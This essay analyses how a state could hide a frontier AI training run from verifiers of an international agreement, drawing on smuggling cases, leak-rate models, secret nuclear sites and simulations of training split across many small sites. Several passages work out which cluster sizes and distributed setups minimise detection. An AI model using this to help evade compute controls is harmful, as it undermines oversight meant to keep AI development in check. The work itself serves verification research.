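Some direct evidence suggests that large orders attract attention. A broker who calls himself William arranged an order worth $120 million, about 2,400 chips, which was big enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia. On its own, a rule like this would push γ above 1. But a buyer can split a large order, and ten orders of 1,000 chips should carry at most about ten times the risk of one, unless a single arrest leads investigators to the other nine. Exposure from purchases therefore seems unlikely to grow much faster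 than the number of chips. It could well grow more slowly if one corrupt insider can supply almost any quantity, as prosecutors allege at Super Micro. Overall, γ seems more likely to be somewhat below 1, which favours larger clusters.

Unlike these smugglers, a state cheating on an AI agreement would control its own customs service and banks, and it could pay for better cover than a fake estate agency. But other governments would presumably search harder for a treaty violation than the United States has searched for smuggled servers.

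### Replacing broken chips

The project would keep buying chips after training starts if it had to replace ones that fail. Meta's Llama 3 run had 0.17 interruptions per chip per year. Many such faults need only a repair, so the rate of permanent chip failure should be lower, but 0.17 can be used as a worst case.

In the worst case, where every interruption destroys a chip, a run on 10,000 chips for 289 days would lose nearly 1,400 of them, or 14% of the cluster. If only one interruption in ten destroyed a chip, the run would lose about 140. A faster run on more chips would lose just as many, but a smaller share of its cluster.

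Even so, a cluster of 10,000 chips could probably do without replacements. If the operators switched off each chip that broke, the run would take 311 days instead of 289 in the worst case. Buying enough spares at the start would raise the setup exposure by about 14% if γ is 1.

A cluster of 1,000 chips is much more vulnerable to chip failures. At the worst-case failure rate, its chips would last less than six years on average and together provide only about 5,800 of the 7,900 chip-years needed. The run could not finish without new chips, and finishing in 7.9 years would require more than 1,000 replacements. At a tenth of that failure rate, the cluster could finish the run without replacements in about eight and a half years.

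Buying replacements from the same supplier could also expose a project's original purchase because, as Epoch AI points out, investigators who catch a repeat offender learn about earlier sales. The project couldn't send broken chips back to the manufacturer either. In *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, Maruccia quotes an Nvidia spokesman as saying that the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products. Verifiers may therefore catch a run that lasts many years through its replacements, but they shouldn't count on this for a run that lasts less than a year.

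### What tracking from the factory would change

AI chips are much easier to track from the factory than to find afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC of Taiwan dominates the advanced packaging these chips need, only three firms make their high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. An agreement could require each new chip to be registered at the factory and tracked through testing, packaging and installation at a monitored site. If that failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories for frontier chips are infeasible now and will remain so for some years. With this register, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the agreement.

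*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to track registered chips. Inspectors can count them on site and install cameras, or servers around the world can confirm the chips' location by sending them signals, since a quick reply can't have come from far away. The electronic method depends on a secret key inside each chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. The counting method would have to be stricter than the audit that allegedly passed 2,107 dummy servers. Inspectors would have discovered that fraud by switching on even a few of the machines at random, but not by reading the serial numbers on their stickers.

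In the setup-exposure formula, tracking raises b for every chip made after the register starts, perhaps enough to deter states from diverting any. It does not affect chips that a state has already hidden. If the state diverts no new chips, its hidden cluster can be no larger than that stock, which shrinks as chips fail.

How much this limits the cheater depends on the size of its stock. If one state held all of the million unaccounted-for chips, it could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in three days, so a ceiling that high would hardly constrain it. The Super Micro case suggests a more realistic range. The servers that prosecutors say reached China would take about 100 days to complete such a run, and the entire $2.5 billion order would take about 20. With either amount hidden, a state could still train quickly from the day the agreement began.

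The register's starting date therefore matters a great deal. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, chips from the most recent year make up about 60% of all the capacity ever sold. If governments began tracking chips one year before an agreement took effect, a state building a secret stock would have to draw it from the remaining 40%. Some export controls are already a step toward such tracking. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

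## Historical cases: how staff numbers and years of secrecy led to exposure

The earlier examples assume, without evidence, that the size-independent hazard, which covers risks such as a disloyal engineer, is 0.1 or 0.2 a year. Past secrets give some idea of a realistic value and of how it changes with the number of people who know.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula that combines people and time. Grimes wanted to show that a faked Moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have come out long ago. The formula assumes that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of revealing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough. For n people the hazard rate is

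φ = 1 − (1 − p)^n

and the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − exp(−φ × t)

When p × n is small, φ is nearly equal to p × n, so doubling the staff adds about as much risk as doubling the time.

To estimate p, Grimes took three scandals that insiders exposed and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time each one came out. PRISM was a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The third scandal concerned unsound evidence from the FBI's forensic laboratory. The last column of the table follows from the same assumption, which implies a hazard rate of ln 2/t for the whole group, where t is the time to exposure.

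| Case | People (upper estimate) | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year | Hazard rate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10^−6 | 0.12 a year |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10^−6 | 0.03 a year |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10^−4 | 0.12 a year |

At the lowest leak rate, if 1,000 people know about a covert training project, the chance that one of them exposes it is 0.4% over one year and 3.2% over eight. At the highest rate, those chances are 20% and 82%. Using the lowest rate, Grimes calculates that a group can have about 2,500 members and keep its risk of exposure below 5% for five years. At the highest rate, the limit would be 42 members.

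### Corrections to the formula

Grimes also applied the formula to groups that shrink as their members die, but it gave wrong results for them. It multiplied the elapsed time by the hazard rate at the end of that time, so the calculated chance that exposure had already happened could fall as time passed. Three days after publication, a reader using the name nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the error by adding up the hazard rate over time. The results for groups of constant size, including those above, did not change.

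The corrected version suits a covert AI project because the project's staff would change as builders leave and researchers arrive. When p × n is small, the cumulative hazard is p times the total number of person-years that people hold the secret. Three hundred builders who know it for one year therefore add as much risk as 100 researchers who know it for three.

A second problem is that the formula treats φ as a rate per unit of time, although φ is a probability and can't exceed 1 however many people are involved. The answer for a very large group therefore depends on the unit. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) works in weeks and finds that a secret shared by 2.1 million telecoms workers would have a 95% chance of exposure within 20 weeks. The same calculation in years, with practically the same leak rate, gives three years. Using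 p × n as the hazard rate avoids this problem. For 1,000 people the change is small, and even at the highest leak rate the one-year risk rises only from 20% to 22%.

### How far to trust the leak rates

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes's three cases, like the smuggling prosecutions, leave out every secret that stayed hidden. The three also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their results in medical journals.

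The headcounts are another weakness. Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 to get a cautious estimate of p, although he knew that far fewer people were aware of PRISM. If only 300 knew, the leak rate would be about 100 times higher.

The hazard rate for the whole group is more useful for choosing a cluster size, because it doesn't depend on the headcount. It ranges from 0.03 to 0.12 a year in these cases, so the invented 0.1 looks reasonable, though perhaps a little high for a secret that nobody is trying to uncover. The NSA had 60 times as many people as the FBI laboratory, and both secrets lasted six years. These cases therefore show no sign that larger secrets come out sooner, but three cases are too few to rule it out.

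Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, spoke out before Snowden did. Little happened until Snowden produced documents. A foreign intelligence service needs less proof than a newspaper, since it can use a tip to decide where to point a satellite. But if it then has to convince other governments, the lack of documents could add months to the response time.

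Grimes considers only leaks from inside, which is the largest difference between his analysis and the case of a covert AI project. He leaves out discovery by outsiders, and so the effect of a foreign intelligence service that pays or persuades people to talk. Under an AI agreement, rival states would certainly try to recruit insiders, and a whistleblower office might offer rewards and protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, partly because a violator could restrict the work to a small, well-vetted group under surveillance.

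Vetting may not identify the staff who are likely to talk. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found that the typical one was middle-aged, well educated and successful within a large organisation. That describes a senior engineer at least as well as a resentful junior. But lists of notable cases favour people with something important to reveal, so the sample doesn't show that senior staff are more likely to talk.

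### How staff numbers grow with the cluster

A larger cluster needs more electricians to build it and more technicians to repair it, but not necessarily more researchers to design the model. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' technical papers: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The developers define a contributor differently, so these numbers don't show how team size grows with the amount of training. The counts also probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. A covert project that copied known methods could manage with fewer researchers, and Baker and colleagues expect AI systems to take over some of the remaining work.

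Figures for data-centre staff are scarcer. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated in 2017 that a typical large data centre supports about 1,700 local jobs during construction and 157 once it is open, some of them probably at suppliers. Building a data centre therefore involves roughly ten times as many people as running it, but we can't tell from an average for one typical site how either number changes with size.

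The core team is the same size for any cluster, so it adds to the size-independent hazard. The number of technicians grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips, so their risk corresponds to β = 1. Builders mainly add setup exposure, but they still know about the site after they leave and can talk at any time during the run.

To see how these effects combine, assume a core team of 200, 2 technicians per 1,000 chips, and 30 builders per 1,000 chips who work for one year. These staffing figures are invented. The core team is in place from the start of construction, and everyone can leak until the run ends. For a 10^26 FLOP run, multiplying the person-years by Grimes's lowest and highest leak rates gives these chances of exposure:

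| Cluster | Person-years | Chance at the lowest leak rate | Chance at the highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips (7.9 years) | 2,070 | 0.8% | 40% |
| 10,000 chips (289 days) | 910 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 100,000 chips (29 days) | 3,470 | 1.4% | 57% |

The small cluster needs few builders, but its core team has to keep the secret for almost nine years, while the large one finishes quickly but needs 3,000 builders. The safest size is about 7,300 chips at any leak rate, because the rate, p, multiplies the whole total. The assumed leak rate changes the risk far more than cluster size does. At the lowest rate, the core team's hazard is below 0.001 a year, and the main argument against a small, slow run almost disappears. At the highest rate, the hazard is about 0.05 a year, half the invented value of 0.1.

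The result also depends on how many builders understand what they are building. If only one in ten did, the safest size would rise to about 23,000 chips, and the lowest risk at the high leak rate would fall from 20% to 9%. Under MIRI's draft, an undeclared cluster of any of these sizes is a violation whatever it is used for, so an electrician wouldn't need to know anything about the model to report it. A verifier could publish the list of declared sites so that anyone who had worked on a data centre could check whether it was legal.

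### Secret nuclear facilities

Secret nuclear plants are a closer parallel than domestic scandals, because states built them while foreign intelligence services were searching for them. The table lists six. The dates come from government statements, declassified documents and IAEA reports, and some are disputed. Natanz and Fordow in Iran, Tarmiya in Iraq and the hall at Yongbyon in North Korea are uranium enrichment plants, and the other two are reactors.

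| Facility | Scale | Start of construction | Foreign intelligence | Public disclosure | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona, Israel | Reactor, about 24 MW of heat | 1958 | Aerial photographs in 1958, identification in 1960 | December 1960 | Photographs, and reports from Americans in Israel |
| Tarmiya, Iraq | Plans for about 90 electromagnetic separators | About 1987 | Mid-1991 | Mid-1991 | A defector, then inspectors who photographed equipment on trucks |
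| Natanz, Iran | Room for about 50,000 centrifuges | 2000 or 2001 | Reportedly before August 2002 | August 2002 | An Iranian opposition group, whose source is disputed |
| Al Kibar, Syria | Reactor, about 25 MW of heat | About 2001 | Suspicion by about 2006, confirmation in spring 2007 | Israeli bombing in September 2007, US account in April 2008 | Photographs from inside the building |
| Fordow, Iran | About 3,000 centrifuges | 2006, after earlier work in 2002–2004 (Iran says 2007) | "Several years" before disclosure, according to US officials | September 2009 | Several kinds of intelligence; Iran declared the site just before the announcement |
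| Yongbyon enrichment hall, North Korea | 2,000 centrifuges | April 2009, according to North Korea | No public evidence of earlier knowledge | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists |

Foreign governments often knew about secret facilities before the public did. The United States had watched Fordow for years before its president announced the discovery, and Israel bombed Al Kibar seven months before American officials publicly explained what the site was. These facilities were therefore hidden from foreign governments for less time than the dates of public disclosure suggest. A covert adversary can't assume that a silent rival has noticed nothing.

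In at least four of the six cases, the buildings appeared in images before anyone outside knew their purpose. American aircraft photographed Dimona two years before analysts were sure it was a reactor. Analysts had seen the building at Al Kibar but couldn't tell what it was for until they obtained photographs of its interior. Coalition aircraft bombed Tarmiya in the Gulf War without knowing it was an enrichment plant, and the first inspectors to visit it afterwards didn't recognise it either. The hall at Yongbyon was in an existing building at one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. All four cases fit the model in which repeated looks at an unrecognisable site add little. Outsiders usually learned a site's purpose through information from a person or a document.

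Inspections alone did badly. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the IAEA's standard safeguards focused on declared sites, especially before the 1990s, and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Outsiders still discovered the weapons programmes linked to those sites, or the states abandoned them, before any produced a weapon. Israel never accepted these safeguards. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

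Human sources may become even more important. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but also spread so much disinformation and noise that trusted insiders would become more valuable.

### Spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of a foreign intelligence service penetrating a huge secret project early. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, including construction workers, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The public learned of it in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union knew far sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist working in Britain, began giving the Soviets British bomb research in 1941, the year before the US Army took over the American effort. He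 later spied for them at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

The project stayed secret from the public better than Grimes's highest leak rate would suggest. If it employed half its peak staff on average over three years, that rate predicts about 47 leaks, each assumed to be enough to expose the whole project. The lowest rate predicts 0.8 leaks, or a 55% chance of exposure. Most workers did not know what they were building, so far fewer people could have revealed it than worked on it.

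The number of people on the project hardly mattered to Soviet intelligence, because a few well-placed people were enough. Fuchs and Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist who volunteered in 1944, both belonged to the scientific core. Each gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, and having it from two sources reassured Soviet scientists that it was not a trick. But the workforce that grew with the project also contained spies. David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied part of the bomb's triggering mechanism, and Russell McNutt, a construction engineer, supplied plans of the Oak Ridge uranium plant.

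Most of these spies acted from political conviction rather than for money. Germany and Japan had few sympathisers among Allied scientists and, as far as historians know, never penetrated the project, although just as many people knew the secret. The hazard rate from espionage thus depended on which country was spying as well as on how many people knew. In an AI project, some researchers might sympathise with the agreement that their government was breaking, and a state short of specialists could not turn them all away. The Manhattan Project had the same difficulty because it needed scientists too urgently to be selective.

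American and British investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, by decoding Soviet messages. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a study of insider threats, warns that organisations tend to underestimate how many spies they have, because the best ones may never be found. The historical record also omits undetected spies, so the true rate of private discovery is probably higher than the known cases suggest.

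### From nuclear plants to training runs

The six nuclear facilities give a crude hazard rate of 0.3 discoveries per facility per year. Foreign services discovered five of them over about 17 years, in total, of secret construction and operation, assuming they took about two years to discover Fordow. The sixth, the hall at Yongbyon, stayed secret for 19 months until North Korea revealed it. The true rate could be lower, because the list omits facilities that were never found, or higher, if foreign services found some facilities earlier than the records show.

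We can't tell from these cases how the hazard grows with size, because the three sites also differ in other important ways. Natanz had room for about 17 times as many centrifuges as Fordow and became public somewhat sooner after construction began, which suggests that size matters a little. But Yongbyon's hall was smaller than Fordow and became public even sooner, because North Korea chose to show it. Fordow was also inside a mountain, while Yongbyon's hall was in an existing building.

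Foreign intelligence identified Dimona, Natanz, Al Kibar and Fordow during construction. Only Tarmiya was already operating when it was discovered. A nuclear plant takes years to build and more years to produce enough material for a weapon, so a discovery after three or four years can still come before the plant has produced that much. By contrast, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could have completed six 10^26 FLOP runs, one after another, in the five years before analysts became suspicious of Al Kibar.

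If the rate of 0.3 a year applied to covert AI projects of any size, a year of construction followed by a 289-day run on 10,000 chips would have a 42% chance of discovery. With 100,000 chips and a 29-day run, the chance would be 28%. If the state instead moved its chips into an existing building within a month, those chances would fall to 23% and 5%. The nuclear record gives little reason to expect better odds of detection when a state uses an existing building, since the only facility on the list that was set up that way is also the only one that foreign intelligence is not known to have found.

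## Models of whole covert projects

Separate estimates of the risk of detection through satellites, purchases and staff don't show whether a project could keep all three risks low at once. Two models published in 2026 cover whole projects. One simulates a single training run split among many small sites, and the other describes a secret research programme that could last more than a decade.

### Training at many small sites

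Large training runs usually take place in one building because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. Newer methods let separate sites each train a copy of the model and combine the results only occasionally, so ordinary internet connections can be enough. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated how much training a developer could do this way without registering any hardware under MIRI's draft agreement, which exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman works at MIRI, so the paper tests the institute's own proposal.

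The simulation gives each site 16 H100-equivalents and a connection of 100 megabits per second, about a third of the average American download speed. It also lets the run last 740 days. That figure comes from the same reasoning as Epoch AI's nine-month limit for openly run projects, in which a run should last no longer than

T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates the formula gives about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that an agreement would slow growth to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, which gives 740 days. This is an assumption about when a long run stops being worthwhile, and it doesn't take the risk of detection into account.

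The table shows the cheapest arrangement the simulation found for each amount of compute.

| Training compute | Sites | Share of computing left after splitting losses | Compute for an equally good model in one cluster | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 80% | 1.3×10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 37% | 6.4×10^24 | $31 million |
| 2.1×10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 101 | 26% | 7.8×10^24 | $91 million |
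| 3.8×10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1) | 625 | 15% | 1.2×10^25 | $441 million |
| 6.6×10^25 FLOP (GPT-5) | 2,880 | 42% | 1.9×10^25 | $2.3 billion |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1×10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The splitting losses arise mainly because the copies drift apart between updates, so averaging them wastes some of the work. The fourth column also accounts for the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model on more text than is efficient. Rahman thinks this column is too pessimistic for moderate amounts of extra text, since developers often choose to do this anyway because smaller models are cheaper to run.

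In the last two rows, pairs of sites share one copy of the model. The splitting losses are smaller, but judging by the number of sites needed, the chips are idle most of the time, waiting for data. A 10^26 FLOP run therefore needs 138 times as many sites as a 10^25 FLOP run. The larger run occupies about 75,000 chips for two years, or 150,000 chip-years, compared with 7,900 chip-years for a single cluster at the speed assumed earlier.

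Nobody has published a run of this kind near this scale. The largest, Covenant-72B, used 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about a two-hundredth of 10^26. The main loss estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion parameters. Rahman extrapolates them to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. With more cautious values for one of the losses, the quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites falls by 49%. However, Covenant-72B, which appeared after the first version of the simulator, did better than the simulator assumed in several respects.

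Rahman considers it well established that such a run could exceed the proposed compute limits, but very uncertain what a run above 10^26 FLOP would require. The simulation also assumes an unlimited supply of good training text, although the largest runs would need tens of trillions of words or word fragments.

### Quieter sites, but more of them

Sixteen H100s draw about 21 kilowatts. Satellites may reveal sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly 500 times as much. A site of this size would also be legal on its own under MIRI's draft, and Rahman doubts that inspectors who found one could always prove that it was part of a larger run. A technician who knew of only one site would have less to report than an electrician working on a large undeclared data centre.

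The combined risk from all the sites can still be large. If each site has the same small chance of exposing the project, this part of the risk behaves as it does when β = 1, so it would be the same for a fast run and a slow one if splitting the run across sites caused no losses.

Splitting a training run across more sites makes it less efficient, which favours the slower run. In the simulation, 34 sites reach 10^25 FLOP in 740 days, or 69 site-years. If the 4,706 sites in the last row worked at the same pace on this smaller run, they would finish in 74 days but use about 950 site-years. Suppose each site has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of exposing the project, and the core team adds a hazard of 0.1 a year. The chance of detection is then 24% for the slow run and 62% for the fast one. If the sites carried no risk, it would be 18% for the slow run and 2% for the fast one.

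A run of 10^26 FLOP split across many sites would use about 9,500 site-years. To keep the chance of detection below 25%, each site's chance of exposing the project would have to stay below 1 in 33,000 per year, even if the core team and the purchases carried no risk. A state might manage this for a rack of machines in a locked room, but someone would still have to install and repair it.

For this reason, Rahman expects a split project to need a much larger team than a single data centre would. An earlier post summarising the work, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), puts the number of sites in the tens of thousands and concludes that an evader could never be sure that every technician would stay silent. The paper's largest arrangement has 4,706 sites, so "thousands" is better supported. With that many sites and one technician for every ten,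 the chance that a technician exposed the project within two years would be 21% at Grimes's highest leak rate and 0.4% at the lowest.

Baker and colleagues expect checks that rely on personnel to keep working where satellite images fail. Splitting training across sites, for example, makes each site harder to see but involves more people. But Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective only against companies and other non-state groups, and "low" against states, because one government's programme can't easily reach insiders in another country. A foreign intelligence service might still recruit them, as the Soviet Union did in the Manhattan Project.

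Rahman doesn't rate any countermeasure "high" against states. Short-notice inspections, a limit on memory, and a chip register with location checks all get "medium". Monitoring internet traffic gets "very low" because each site sends too little data to stand out.

Detecting one site of a split run also may not be enough to stop it, because some training methods tolerate the loss of individual sites. Rahman thinks that evidence from one inspected site could lead to others, and recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across the suspected network. The response time, L, would then include the time needed to find enough sites to disrupt the run. If that takes months, early detection helps the verifier much less than it would with a single cluster.

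Rahman recognises the trade-off between cluster size and run duration but doesn't calculate detection probabilities. Rahman notes that whistleblowing and intelligence work make long runs riskier, while extra sites and spending make large clusters riskier, and predicts that some evaders would train for as long as the economic limit allows. Rahman adds that even six months would be enough to exceed the proposed thresholds. In that time, the 34-site arrangement would reach about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, which is above MIRI's cap of 10^24, but the two-site arrangement would reach only about 3×10^23.

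### The memory limit in MIRI's rule

The simulation led MIRI to change the definition of a cluster that owners must register. The original definition counted only computing capacity. It already covered separate machines working together over a network, so splitting training among small sites was illegal, but this was hard to enforce because each site looked legal on its own.

Under the new definition, a cluster also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have so much memory for their speed that a site using them could stay under the old limit and hold a much larger model than 16 H100s could. Rahman calculates that the new rule cuts the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

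An evader would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality. MIRI says the rule nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, while the paper gives an increase of roughly 50% for a 10^25 FLOP run. The extra sites probably matter more than the extra cost. In the example with a 1-in-1,000 risk per site, they would raise the chance of detecting the 34-site run from 24% to 42%.

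The rule doesn't affect every arrangement in the table. The sites in the rows for 10^24, 6.6×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP have 1,280 gigabytes each, so they would remain below the registration limit. The sites in the three rows between 10^24 and 6.6×10^25 exceed it. The rule makes evasion harder in the middle of the range, where splitting was cheapest relative to its results, but it doesn't stop somebody from exceeding MIRI's cap with 32 chips. Rahman presents it as a way to strengthen the other checks by making evasion more expensive and complex.

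The burden on honest users would be small. Research workstations with four to eight graphics chips fall below the limit, and so do standard eight-chip H100 servers, which have 640 gigabytes of memory.

### A secret programme in *AI 2040*

The second model is part of *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, its earlier scenario about rapid AI progress. *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks governments should do. In its "Plan A", the United States and China put almost all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect, and delay superintelligence until 2040. They let companies train better models under a capability ceiling that rises over time.

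A hidden project would matter most in this plan if it could set off an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement by doing AI research. The group estimates the risk in a supplement on covert AI projects. The figures below are second-hand, from the group's replies to readers, comments that quote the supplement, and a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text.

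A comment under AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, quotes the supplement's central result. The supplement estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips one year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement of the plan are competent.

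The earlier question about setup exposure was how likely a cluster of a given size is to be detected. This estimate instead gives the size a state could reach without clear proof against it, though weaker evidence could still start an investigation. According to one reply, the median doesn't yet account for detection, presumably meaning detection after the diversion.

The scenario uses a smaller project. An author explains that in the branch where a covert project exists, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. About half of the worldwide total goes to AI research and development, so the covert project has about 1/200 as much research computing as everyone else combined. Half a million is a reasonable assumption, since Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China by the end of 2025 is already higher and amounts to roughly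 a third of that country's computing capacity.

At the speed used for the earlier calculations, such a cluster would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in six days and could complete about 60 such runs in a year. It would also be far too large to hide in one ordinary building. Even at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, it would draw about 220 MW, the same as 22 sites of 10 MW each.

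### How fast the hidden project would advance

The argument relies mainly on the project being slow. AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion would take six times as long with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same factor applied to each further tenfold reduction, a project with a two-hundredth of the computing power would be about 60 times slower, with a range of 18 to 120 across that interval. This extrapolates well beyond the single tenfold reduction that the estimate covers.

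*Introducing Plan A*, Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, covers a case in which inspectors trace 98.5% of all chips and one secret project has the other 1.5%, which is close to the top of the supplement's range. That share would be about 3 million H100-equivalents in early 2029. In the summary's estimate, such a project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion. By the same rule, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would take about four times as long.

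A hidden project also depends on algorithms. Plan A makes AI research public, so new methods would reach the hidden project too. To limit this advantage, the plan slows progress in algorithms and relies more on growing computing capacity, which doesn't leak in the same way. A state could also steal a finished model, or train its own on the outputs of a better one, and skip years of work without adding any chips. Plan A lists both as open problems, and its scenario assumes that governments can eventually agree on whether model theft is preventable.

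Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the plan, likewise write that a project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with open projects. If the legal ceiling rises faster than a secret project's models improve, the project gains little and could end up behind everyone else, even if it stays hidden for twenty years.

### Guesses about detection

In the replies, one author writes that detection of a project this size seems "very likely" even without new technology. The same author would be very confident by 2040 that no covert project existed, because they expect better tools, including lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without revealing their secrets. But AI Futures Project says that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects during the writing and that substantial uncertainty remains.

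One reader who commented on the scenario guessed that espionage would have an over 70% chance of uncovering a covert project. The comment gives no calculation or time period, and it refers to a project with 100,000 hidden chips in a world where the great powers have dismantled the supply chain for AI chips. A 70% chance over ten years would mean a hazard rate of 0.12 a year, the same as in two of Grimes's three scandals, while the same chance over forty years would mean 0.03, as in the third. The crude rate of 0.3 a year from secret nuclear plants would give a 95% chance of detection within ten years.

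The same reader expects other powers to bomb any covert project they discover, and doubts that either the United States or China would risk running one if both feared AI enough to sign such a deal. Another commenter replied that fear would only lead them to agree on a lower limit, and that each would still be tempted to exceed it secretly because doing so would increase its power.

The risk of exposure may also continue after the research succeeds. The first commenter argues that a state would probably have to use a secret model to build robots, weapons or more computing capacity, and that others would notice. This argument is less reassuring under Plan A, where large numbers of robots and data centres already exist and a state could try to run its secret model on them. AI Futures Project cites a related criticism from the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the plan's large stock of legal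 chips "dry tinder" because a state could quickly redirect them if the agreement broke down.

### When there is no single run to finish

*AI 2040* suggests an objection to the simple theory, which assumes that a cheater has a known amount of computing to do and stops being exposed to detection when it is finished. A secret programme may instead involve years of experiments, failed runs and gradual improvements. More chips speed it up, but nobody can say in advance when it will end.

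The first difference is that research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of chips. If ten times the computing makes progress six times faster, speed grows with the 0.78th power of the number of chips, because 10^0.78 is about 6. The time to reach a given capability then shrinks as 1/N^0.78, and the cumulative hazard is proportional to

h(N)/N^0.78

The break-even value for the average exponent falls from 1 to 0.78, or to between 0.54 and 0.90 across the authors' interval. A hazard proportional to the number of chips, which left the cheater indifferent between cluster sizes when the break-even value was 1, now makes additional chips a disadvantage once the cluster is large enough.

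The next table uses the earlier example, in which the size-independent and size-dependent hazards are both 0.1 a year at 10,000 chips. It leaves out setup exposure.

| Size exponent | Safest size for a run of fixed compute | Safest size for research | Range for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 10,000 chips | 8,000 | 6,100 to 9,100 |
| β = 1.5 | 16,000 | 10,500 | 6,900 to 13,200 |
| β = 1 | No upper limit | 35,000 | 12,000 to 93,000 |
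| β = 0.5 | No upper limit | No upper limit | No upper limit |

The change is small where the hazard grows steeply and large near β = 1, the value that random chip checks imply. But these figures apply the estimate to clusters much smaller than those it was made for. Below some size, a project may be unable to run the experiments it needs.

Setup exposure has the opposite effect, because a longer programme gives a cheater more reason to accept the large initial risk of building a bigger cluster. Suppose a research goal would take ten years on 10,000 chips, with the same rates as in the earlier setup example: a hazard of 0.2 a year during the work and a setup exposure of 0.05 for every 10,000 chips. The safest cluster then has about 69,000 chips, nearly four times as many as for a single 10^26 FLOP run. It reaches the goal in 2.2 years with a 55% chance of detection, compared with 87% for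 the 10,000-chip cluster. If speed were proportional to the number of chips, the safest size would be similar, at 63,000 chips, but the chance of detection would fall to 47%.

### Exposure that ends on somebody else's date

A covert project without a goal of known size can end for reasons outside the project. Alexander's main worry about going too slowly is that the agreement will collapse, and he points out that the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. Once an agreement ends, the state no longer has to hide its cluster, and any lead it has gained helps it in an open race.

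If the state expects this to happen on a particular date, a larger cluster lets it make more progress before then but doesn't shorten its exposure. In the example with β = 1 and an agreement that lasts five years, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a 63% chance of detection over that period. A cluster of 50,000 has a 95% chance but does about 3.5 times as much research. The smaller cluster is always safer in this case, but the number of chips the state should use also depends on how much it values the extra progress, so secrecy alone doesn't determine the best size.

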